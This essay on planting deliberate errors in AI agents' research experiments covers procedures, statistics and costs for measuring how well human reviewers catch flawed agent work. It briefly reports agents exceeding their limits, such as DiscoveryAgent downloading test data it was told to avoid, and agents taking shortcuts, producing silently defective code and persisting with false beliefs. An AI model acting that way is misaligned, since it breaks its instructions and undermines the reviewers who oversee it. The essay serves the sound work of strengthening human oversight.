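The closest real trial is in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system of the same name that runs long research projects. The researchers used AI to write a paper about one of the system's projects, which predicted the effects of mutations on proteins, and planted 36 errors in the text. Each error misrepresented what the project's code or logs showed. Eight people then had an hour each to review the paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and could not use AI. The other four also had the project's full records and an AI assistant that could search them.

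The four people without AI together found one planted error, an average of 0.25 each. Those with the assistant found an average of 3.5 each, only about 10% of the errors. Queen and colleagues report this as a 14-fold improvement, but that ratio would have halved if the group without AI had found one more error. The low scores are also weak evidence of how well people find natural errors, because the researchers had removed the planted errors that were easy to spot. The group without AI reported 20 other problems that matched no planted error, and the study doesn't show how many of those were real.

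### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. In each of two rounds, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a visible defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Before people could hand in a task, the code had to pass automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality. Code with a visible defect failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem, while code with a silent defect passed.

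In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could find this by reading the code carefully or by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should total zero. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so a laboratory can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking how confident they feel. Programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven people in the first group and six in the second.

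Few of the failures came from doing nothing, since people checked more than they had to in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. A drill that records only hits and misses wouldn't distinguish someone who never thought to test refunds from someone who saw the wrong total and accepted it, though they need different help.

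After the first round, people saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%). They recognised defects more often, though they were no more likely to make extra checks. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. People fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

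This is encouraging for drills with feedback, but the study was small and everyone received feedback, so practice alone could explain the gain. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. That suggests a lower criterion for judging code to be wrong, but the main results don't show whether people also began to change correct code. Both rounds took place in one session, so we don't know whether the gain would last a month.

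The study also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, people fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9.1%). Those 11 tasks came from just six people, too few to conclude that a failure keeps people alert for a single task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

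A better reason for doubt is that, overall, people fixed nearly the same share of silent defects that came before the visible failure (38.9%) as of those that came after it (40%). If a failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Chance or a few hard tasks probably explain much of the gap, so these figures are a poor basis for deciding how often to plant errors.

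### Choosing the claim and the setting

The organiser should start by writing down a claim to test and what the laboratory will do if it is false. The claim might be that reviewers find at least half of the errors that would change an experiment's conclusion. If they find fewer, the laboratory would have a second person review any experiment that other work depends on.

That claim is about ordinary work, so the organiser should test it by planting errors in live experiments. Sandbox copies of old experiments are better for testing whether a training course helps, and for practice sessions, where the organiser can plant errors in half of the copies.

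Even a laboratory that wants live seeding should begin with a few sandbox copies. These let the organiser practise making a convincing error, rerunning the experiment and removing every trace of the error without risking real research.

### Planting an error after the agent has finished

The organiser should plant the error only after the agent has finished the experiment and written its report. An agent that is still working might repair the error, or use the faulty result to decide what to try next. The reviewer would then see an experiment that had gone in a different direction, and the organiser would have no sound version to go back to.

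Once the agent has finished, the organiser can proceed as follows.

1. Pick the experiment at random, save the original where nobody can change it, and work on a copy.
2. Introduce one error, preferably adapted from one that the laboratory has made before.
3. Rerun every step that depends on the changed part, then update the logs, graphs and report to match.
4. Ask a colleague who won't review the experiment to confirm that the error is real, changes the conclusion and is visible in the material reviewers receive.
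5. Record the error, what will count as finding it, and how to remove it. Then lock the record.
6. Put the copy in the normal review queue in place of the original, and stop people and agents from using either version until the drill ends.

The third step makes code errors slow to plant. Queen and colleagues avoided it by changing only the paper, which takes much less work. But an error of that kind tests only whether reviewers compare the text with the code and logs, not whether they would notice that the code itself is wrong.

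How often to plant errors depends on the drill's purpose. Over a long drill, a small, constant chance of planting an error in each experiment is enough to measure how well a team detects them, but keeping reviewers alert takes a much higher rate.

### Reviewing, revealing and removing

Reviewers should have the same time, tools and access during the drill as they usually do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where coding agents seemed to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They argue that people can oversee agents only if they have enough time, knowledge and authority to act on what they find. If a reviewer normally has 20 minutes for each experiment but gets two hours in the drill, she may find errors she would usually miss, and her laboratory will learn little about its ordinary reviews.

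The organiser also needs to know how reviewers treat sound work. In the study described in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of public software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. The rejections aren't necessarily false alarms, since the maintainers may have spotted real weaknesses or had higher standards. But without this comparison, someone could have blamed the AI for every rejection of its changes. In a drill, experiments that a colleague has already rebuilt from scratch can serve as the comparison.

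After the review, the organiser reveals the planted error when reviewers were promised it would be revealed, withdraws the faulty copy and sends the original for review. This last step is easy to forget, but it is necessary because nobody has yet checked the original. For the same reason, airport screeners have to look at a bag again after the software removes a fake gun image from its X-ray.

The organiser then has to find everything that used the faulty copy. DiscoveryAgent's developers had to do something similar after a real error, when the system downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid during one project. Because the system saves its state after every step, they could identify the round where this happened and rerun the project from the end of round five with stronger controls. They then checked that the later rounds hadn't used the test data. A laboratory that doesn't keep such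 records shouldn't plant errors in live work.

### How planted errors can spread

A planted error is more likely to escape in AI-run research than at an airport, because agents can start using a result within minutes. DiscoveryAgent, for instance, gives its agents a summary of all earlier findings at the start of each round, so a faulty result in that summary could influence every later experiment.

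The organiser can't rely on those agents to notice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to examine 95 runs in which teams of agents failed at a task. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the study left out runs in which an agent noticed the problem and went on to succeed. Still, they show that agents can continue for a long time with a false belief.

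Restoring a saved state won't undo everything either. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent renamed a user account on a company's chat system, and returning the agent to an earlier state would have left the account with the wrong name. If an agent has already emailed a planted result to a colleague or copied it into a shared document, somebody has to correct it by hand. Keeping the result away from other agents until the drill ends is much safer.

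Many experiments may use the same shared program to load data, so an error planted there could damage all of them. The organiser should put the error in a private copy and block anyone from merging that copy into the shared version. A reviewer who finds the error may try to fix it in the shared version, where nothing is wrong, so the contact person has to answer questions quickly.

Planted errors can also end up in training data. If a laboratory trains new models on experiments that its reviewers have approved, and a reviewer misses a planted error, the model will learn from a flawed experiment labelled as good work. Ebadian and colleagues forbid training models on their collection of flawed proposals, and they put a unique marker in the files so that developers can detect the files. A marker would give the error away in a live drill, so the laboratory should keep all experiments out of its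 training data until the organiser has cleared them, and add the marker when it archives the faulty copies.

### When an AI finds the error first

Many laboratories will have an AI check an experiment before a person sees it, and that AI may find the planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers, though the weakest systems missed most of the obvious ones.

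AI is especially good at finding claims that contradict the records. Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project, half of which they had altered. With the project's records, the best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flagged claims that were actually altered. Without them, it scored 0.27. If an organiser changes a result but forgets to update the logs, an AI can easily find the error, which will also look unlike a natural one.

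The organiser has to plant the error before the AI check, because otherwise the reviewer would receive the AI's approval of a different version of the code. If the AI then repairs the error before the human review, the drill hasn't tested the reviewer. The organiser should therefore count separately the errors that the AI repaired, those it pointed out to the reviewer, and those it missed. The reviewer's own hit rate should come only from the errors that the AI missed, since those it pointed out test whether the reviewer takes a correct warning seriously.

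Agents can also reveal the drill. If a reviewer asks the agent why it wrote a certain line, the agent might check the file's history and reply that somebody else changed it. The organiser should give the reviewer's agent access only to the faulty copy and a matching history. If the reviewer still learns that the error was planted, the organiser should leave it out of the hit rate.

Finally, a laboratory may blame an agent for an error that a person planted. Suppose an agent runs 500 experiments and reviewers correctly reject 25 of them, or 5%. If the organiser plants errors in another 15 and reviewers find nine, the agent's apparent error rate rises to nearly 7%. The laboratory might then replace the agent or trust it less than it should. If the laboratory uses reviewers' verdicts to train the agent, it would also penalise the agent for errors it didn't make. The organiser should remove the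 verdicts on the 15 altered experiments from the agent's record before anyone uses them, and tell reviewers afterwards that the planted errors were not in the agent's original code.

### Ten reviewers and 62 planted errors

Suppose ten reviewers together check 40 experiments a week, and each experiment has a 3% chance of containing a planted error. The laboratory would plant about 62 errors a year, or six per reviewer. If the team finds 60% of them, the 95% interval for its true hit rate is about 48% to 71%.

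This result shows that the team probably misses at least 29% of errors like these, so the laboratory shouldn't treat a single approval as strong evidence that an experiment is sound. It doesn't quite confirm that reviewers find at least half of the errors, because the interval extends below 50%.

The results are nearly useless for judging individual reviewers. A reviewer who finds four of six planted errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The organiser also picks experiments at random, so some reviewers might receive only two or three planted errors while others receive ten.

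The interval for the group assumes that the organiser plants 62 different errors, but many laboratories won't have that many good ones. If the organiser has only 20 and gives each to about three reviewers, the interval could widen to about 44% to 76% if some errors are much easier to find than others. An AI check can also widen the interval. If it catches 70% of the 62 errors first, only about 19 reach the reviewers without a warning, and a hit rate of 60% would have an interval of about 38% to 78%.

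The laboratory could repeat the drill the following year to see whether its reviewers had improved, but it would detect only a large change. With 62 errors each year, the true hit rate would have to rise from 60% to about 82% to give the laboratory an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Each reviewer would receive a planted error only about once every eight weeks on average, so this drill would do little to keep anyone in practice. A laboratory that also wants to give its reviewers practice should add sessions with sandbox copies and keep those results separate from the drill's.

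### Following one error from planting to debrief

An AI agent has tested a new way to train a model that sorts customers' messages by topic. It trained the model on 10,000 of its 12,000 labelled messages and kept the other 2,000 as a validation set to compare the new method with the old one. The old method sorted 83% of the validation messages correctly and the new one 84%, so the agent concludes in its report that the new method makes little difference.

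On Monday, a random draw selects this experiment. Maria, the organiser, saves the original and opens a copy. The script for the new method loads all 12,000 messages from two files, then removes the validation messages by ID number. Maria changes how the script reads the IDs in one of the files, so half of the validation messages no longer match the list of IDs to remove and stay in the training data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used a similar method, changing an AI system's code so that the training set included the test set, then altering the logs to match.

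Maria retrains the model. It has already seen the answers to the 1,000 leaked messages, so it now gets 96% of them right, compared with 84% of the other 1,000. Its overall score rises to 90%. The new method appears to beat the old one by seven points instead of one, and Maria updates the report to say so. She then writes the record.

| Entry | What Maria writes |
|---|---|
| **Error** | 1,000 of the 2,000 validation messages are also in the training data for the new method |
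| **Effect** | The new method scores 90% instead of 84% |
| **Where a reviewer could see it** | The training log shows 11,000 messages instead of 10,000; the two sets have 1,000 IDs in common |
| **What counts as a hit** | The reviewer says that the training and validation data overlap, or rejects the result because of the extra 1,000 messages |
| **What doesn't count** | "90% seems high", with no reason given |
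| **Removal** | Withdraw the copy, restore the original and search for the experiment's number in all later work |
| **Latest date for revealing it** | Ten working days after the review |

Tom, who isn't reviewing the experiment, runs the script and confirms that 1,000 messages are in both sets. He also makes sure that the file dates look normal and that other agents can't read the result. The laboratory's AI checker examines the copy and finds nothing wrong. Tom locks the record, and on Wednesday Leila receives the copy along with her other reviews.

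Leila spends 40 minutes on it. She confirms that the validation list contains 2,000 messages, then reruns the evaluation and gets the reported 90%. Neither check could have revealed the leak. She also opens the training log, which shows 11,000 training messages, and then approves the experiment.

The following Monday, Maria tells Leila about the error and withdraws the copy. Maria then searches for the experiment's number and finds that no agent has used the result. A colleague has put the seven-point improvement into a draft presentation, however, and she asks him to take it out. Another reviewer checks the original experiment.

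Maria and Leila then spend half an hour discussing the review. Leila remembers the figure of 11,000, but she had assumed the new method used extra data. Like some of the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, she saw the evidence but misread it. Maria suggests calculating the expected number of training messages before opening the log, and they try this on two other old experiments, one of which has a leak.

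Maria records one miss in the team's results and marks the agent's original code as free of this error. The laboratory adds an automatic check for messages that appear in both sets. That check will catch most leaks of this kind, so Maria takes this error out of her collection and starts looking for another.

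## What drills cost, and when another check is better value

Maria's single planted error took up three people's time and delayed an experiment by a week. The laboratory could have spent that time on second reviews or automatic checks.

### What other organisations have spent

The Houston Forensic Science Center spent about $30,000 on supplies for its blind tests in 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Nearly all of this went on blood tubes for the toxicology section. Fake fingerprint cases cost only $20, because staff used their own prints. By comparison, the center spent about $28,000 on declared tests from outside suppliers.

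Staff time probably cost more. Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time people. In 2018 the center aimed to plant about 71 cases a month, or 5% of its workload. If two people each work 1,800 hours a year, that comes to about four hours per planted case, not counting the time analysts spend on them.

Part of that time goes into making the cases convincing. To plant a mobile phone, staff buy one and ask people they know to call and text it for a while so that it has a plausible history, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. Staff also have to investigate their own mistakes. In one case, an analyst unexpectedly found methamphetamine in a planted cocaine sample because the staff who prepared it had contaminated it. Work like this may help explain why only 10% of forensic laboratories in a 2014 survey ran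 blind tests, although 98% ran some kind of proficiency test, according to CSAFE.

Starting a programme can also be expensive. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees as it chose a supplier of simulated phishing emails. The company spent about 1,800 staff hours, worth roughly €54,000, before the programme began, not counting the price of the product. That is less than €2 per employee, but a laboratory with ten reviewers would have to spread its set-up costs over far fewer people.

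At American airports, much of the work of covert testing comes after the test. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* analysed 12,000 covert tests from the 2017 financial year. About 30 airport staff served on six teams that travelled to other airports to check the local results. Testers usually met the screeners and their supervisors afterwards, and by law a screener who failed had to retrain before doing that task again. After the poor results of 2015, the TSA gave all its screeners an eight-hour course, according to GAO. A laboratory that runs a drill should likewise set aside time to act on the results.

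### Delay, false alarms, escaped seeds and lost trust

A planted error holds up the real experiment until the organiser reveals it. If a laboratory plants 1.2 errors a week and holds each experiment for two weeks, it will have two or three experiments on hold at any time. Two weeks is short compared with LIGO's six months, but the delay could matter if an experiment is urgent.

Drills can also produce more reports than an organisation can handle. The company that Brunken and colleagues studied had abandoned an earlier phishing programme during testing because employees' reports and questions overwhelmed its service desk.

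A planted item that isn't removed after a drill can do far more harm than the rest of the drill. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* describes a case from January 2010, when Slovakian border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage to test a sniffer dog. The dog found them, but its handler removed one batch, went to another job and forgot the second, which flew to Dublin with the passenger. The police quickly realised the mistake and sent a message, but it went to the airline's baggage handlers, who said it didn't indicate an emergency. Three days later, Irish police raided the man's flat, arrested him and evacuated nearby buildings. They released him the same afternoon, and Slovakia's interior minister apologised.

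The dog passed its test, so a record of hits and misses would have shown a success. The drill failed because one person had to remember to remove the explosives, and because the warning went to people who didn't understand it. A laboratory can reduce the risk with little effort by having a second person confirm that the organiser has withdrawn each faulty copy.

Lost trust is harder to measure. CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that secret tests make employees feel watched and turn the security team into an enemy. This is advice rather than a measurement. Houston's director turned the tests into a contest by promising a $10 gift card to any analyst who correctly identified a planted case and charging a dollar for a wrong guess. He gave out about a dozen cards in four years, and analysts enjoyed the contest. It also showed the organisers which details gave the cases away. However, Hundl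 and colleagues say that the prize made analysts extremely aware of the programme. That awareness could distort the results of a drill meant to measure ordinary reviews.

### Catch trials compared with a second reader

A laboratory that can afford more checking might plant errors for its existing reviewers or have a second person review everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested similar choices on a simulated screening task, in two experiments with 34 people each, mostly students with no training in mammography.

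In the double-screening method, which Australian clinics use, two people searched each image separately and a third settled any disagreement. In the other method, only one person searched each image, which left time for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. People knew about the catch trials and got feedback only on those. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, but the catch trials raised the overall share to 44%, which means there were about 18 planted targets for every natural one.

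In the first experiment, people had to tell a faint letter T from an L. In the second, they had to find a fuzzy oval that imitated a malignant tumour and ignore ovals with sharp edges. The researchers used computer resampling to estimate the odds that each result was higher with catch trials than with double screening.

| Odds that catch trials gave a higher... | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
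| **Hit rate** | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| **False-alarm rate** | 6 to 1 | More than 1,000 to 1 |
| **Sensitivity (*d′*)** | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

People therefore probably missed fewer targets with catch trials, but the odds of this were nine to one, and the usual standard of evidence requires at least 19 to one. The clearest result was that false alarms nearly tripled in the second experiment, to about 20%. The researchers concluded that catch trials were unlikely to improve sensitivity over double screening and didn't recommend a clinical trial.

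The researchers meant the two methods to involve the same workload, but in the letter experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when there were catch trials, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. Some of the extra hits may have come from searching for longer. With the simulated tumours, people took about 15 seconds under either method.

The experiments leave open whether catch trials help. They didn't test one reader working alone without catch trials, so the results can't separate the effect of planting targets from the effect of removing the second reader. One reader with catch trials did about as well as two without, which might mean that catch trials helped or that the second reader added little. The paper cites earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Each experiment also had only seven pairs of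 readers, too few to rule out a useful difference in either direction.

The rules for confirming a target also differed. Under double screening, a target that only one reader had reported went to one more person. With catch trials, such a target counted if either of two more people agreed, which gave both real targets and false alarms an extra chance to be confirmed.

### Would the result apply to people who review experiments?

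The researchers argue that trained radiologists would probably do no better, because radiologists also have false-alarm rates of around 20%. This doesn't apply directly to code, because a reviewer can often settle a suspicion with a quick test. But whether a baseline had enough tuning is more a matter of judgement, so drills on that question might lead to more disputes without better decisions.

A second reviewer may also be more useful for checking experiments than images. Both students were looking for the same shape with the same skills, but a laboratory can pair a statistician with an engineer, who are less likely to miss the same errors.

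The biggest difference is the number of planted errors. A laboratory that plants errors in 3% of its experiments, when 5% contain natural ones, has 0.6 planted errors for every natural one instead of 18. A drill at that rate probably wouldn't make reviewers much more suspicious, so it would produce few of the extra false alarms, but also few of the extra hits. Any lasting improvement would have to come mainly from what reviewers learn in the debriefs.

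### A cost calculation for ten reviewers

This table uses the ten-reviewer drill described earlier to illustrate the costs involved. Every figure is an assumption, which a laboratory should replace with its own.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| **Experiments reviewed each week** | 40 |
| **Time for one review** | 1.5 hours |
| **Planted errors each week** | 1.2 |
| **Total time for one planted error, including its review** | 4 hours |
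| **Experiments with a natural flaw** | 5%, or 2 a week |
| **Hit rate of every reviewer without drills** | 50% |
| **Increase in the hit rate from drills** | 10 percentage points |

The drill takes 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 hours a week, or 8% of the 60 hours reviewers spend on reviews. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 60% catches an average of 0.2 more of the two flawed experiments each week. Catching each extra one takes 4.8 ÷ 0.2 = 24 hours of drills.

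Having a second reviewer check every experiment would take another 60 hours a week. The first reviewer misses one of the two flawed experiments, and an independent second reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it. Each extra flaw caught would therefore take 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 hours, five times as many as with the drill.

The drill loses this advantage if it raises the hit rate by less than two points, because it would then also take more than 120 hours per flaw. Nobody has measured the gain from regular drills in ordinary reviews of experiments. The closest figures come from the BMJ's training and the coding-agent study. The BMJ's training raised detection by about 11 points but had no measurable effect six months later. In the coding-agent study, people improved by 24 points within one session, but there was no control group. A lasting gain of ten points may well be optimistic.

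A laboratory couldn't settle the question from its own drills. It would need about 9,800 planted errors in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52%. Even detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 in each, or six years of planting at this rate.

Other assumptions matter too:

- If each planted error takes ten hours instead of four, the cost per extra flaw rises from 24 hours to 60. This could easily happen if the organiser has to rerun a long experiment and correct all its logs.
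- If setting up the drill takes 100 hours, the cost in the first year is about 34 hours per flaw.
- If reviewers become more cautious and spend 10% longer on every review, that adds six hours a week, more than the planted errors themselves. The cost per flaw would then be 54 hours.
- If drills make reviewers wrongly flag another 5% of sound experiments, and each false alarm takes two hours to resolve, the cost rises to about 43 hours.
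- If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what the first one misses, because they have similar blind spots, a second review costs 240 hours per flaw. The drill would then need to raise the hit rate by only one point to match it.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can find another 4.8 hours a week. If reviewers have to give up about three real reviews to make time for the drill, the hit rate must rise by more than four points before the laboratory catches more flaws than it did without the drill.

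Whether 24 hours is worth spending depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. It is too much if a typical flaw wastes a day of someone's work, but very little if a flaw could lead the laboratory to release an unsafe model.

### Other ways to spend the hours

Several other checks may catch errors more cheaply than either drills or universal second reviews. The costs below also rest on assumed figures.

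| Check | Hours per extra flaw caught | What it tells the laboratory about its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check for data leaks** | About 4 | Nothing, unless reviewers finish before they see its result |
| **AI review** | About 8 | The same |
| **Drill that raises the hit rate by 10 points** | 24 | Their hit rate on planted errors |
| **Second review of risky experiments** | 30 | A rough hit rate, probably too high |
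| **Second review of everything** | 120 | A better estimate, but still probably too high |
| **Rebuilding random approved experiments** | 390 | Which natural errors they miss |

An automatic check is usually the best value for a known kind of error. Suppose a tenth of the laboratory's natural flaws are data leaks, about ten a year, and reviewers miss half of them. A check that takes 20 hours a year to write and maintain would catch the five that reviewers miss, which is four hours of work for each extra leak caught. But it can't catch errors that nobody has thought to check for.

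The figure for AI review assumes that the AI finds a quarter of the flaws that reviewers miss and wrongly flags 10% of sound experiments, and that each false flag takes half an hour to dismiss. It excludes computing costs. A laboratory that already uses AI review already has this benefit, and the flaws it still misses are probably harder for another AI system to find.

Second reviews are much better value if the laboratory can choose experiments that are more likely to be wrong, such as those with new code or surprising results. If one in five of those experiments has a flaw, rather than one in 20, finding each extra flaw takes 30 hours instead of 120.

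Rerunning an experiment takes people little time if an agent does it. A rerun with a different random seed can expose a lucky result, but a data leak will usually produce the same high score again, as it did when Leila reran the evaluation. Rebuilding the experiment from scratch is more thorough. If a rebuild takes ten hours and one approved experiment in 39 is flawed, the laboratory will need about 390 hours to find each flaw. Rebuilding is therefore an inefficient way to catch errors, but it can reveal natural errors that every reviewer and automatic check has missed, which a drill can't do.

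Reviewers could also check fewer experiments in more depth. Suppose they spend three hours on each of 20 experiments and leave the other 20 unreviewed. If they choose at random, they would have to catch every flaw in those 20 to match the one flaw a week they catch now. If they can pick 20 experiments that contain 80% of the flaws, they need to catch only 63% of the flaws in them. Deeper reviews don't measure detection, since nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers still miss.

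A laboratory can get some measure of how well human reviewers detect errors by withholding the results of automatic checks and AI reviews until the reviewer has finished, then counting how many of the confirmed errors the reviewer also found. This costs almost nothing and uses natural errors, but there may be few of them. If reviewers find five of ten leaks in a year, their true hit rate on leaks could be from about 24% to 76%.

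Second reviews have the same limitation unless the laboratory does very many. In the 4.8 hours a week that the drill takes, a second reviewer could check about three experiments and would find only about four flaws a year. The drill produces 62 known errors in the same time. Measuring reviewers' performance is therefore a much stronger reason to run a drill than hoping to improve it, because measurement doesn't depend on any gain in the hit rate.

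The measurement can also help the laboratory decide which check to add next. If every reviewer's hit rate is 90% instead of 50%, a second review of everything takes about 330 hours per extra flaw found, because the first reviewer leaves so little to find. A year of planted errors takes about 250 hours, while a year of second reviews takes more than 3,000, so it makes sense to run the drill first.
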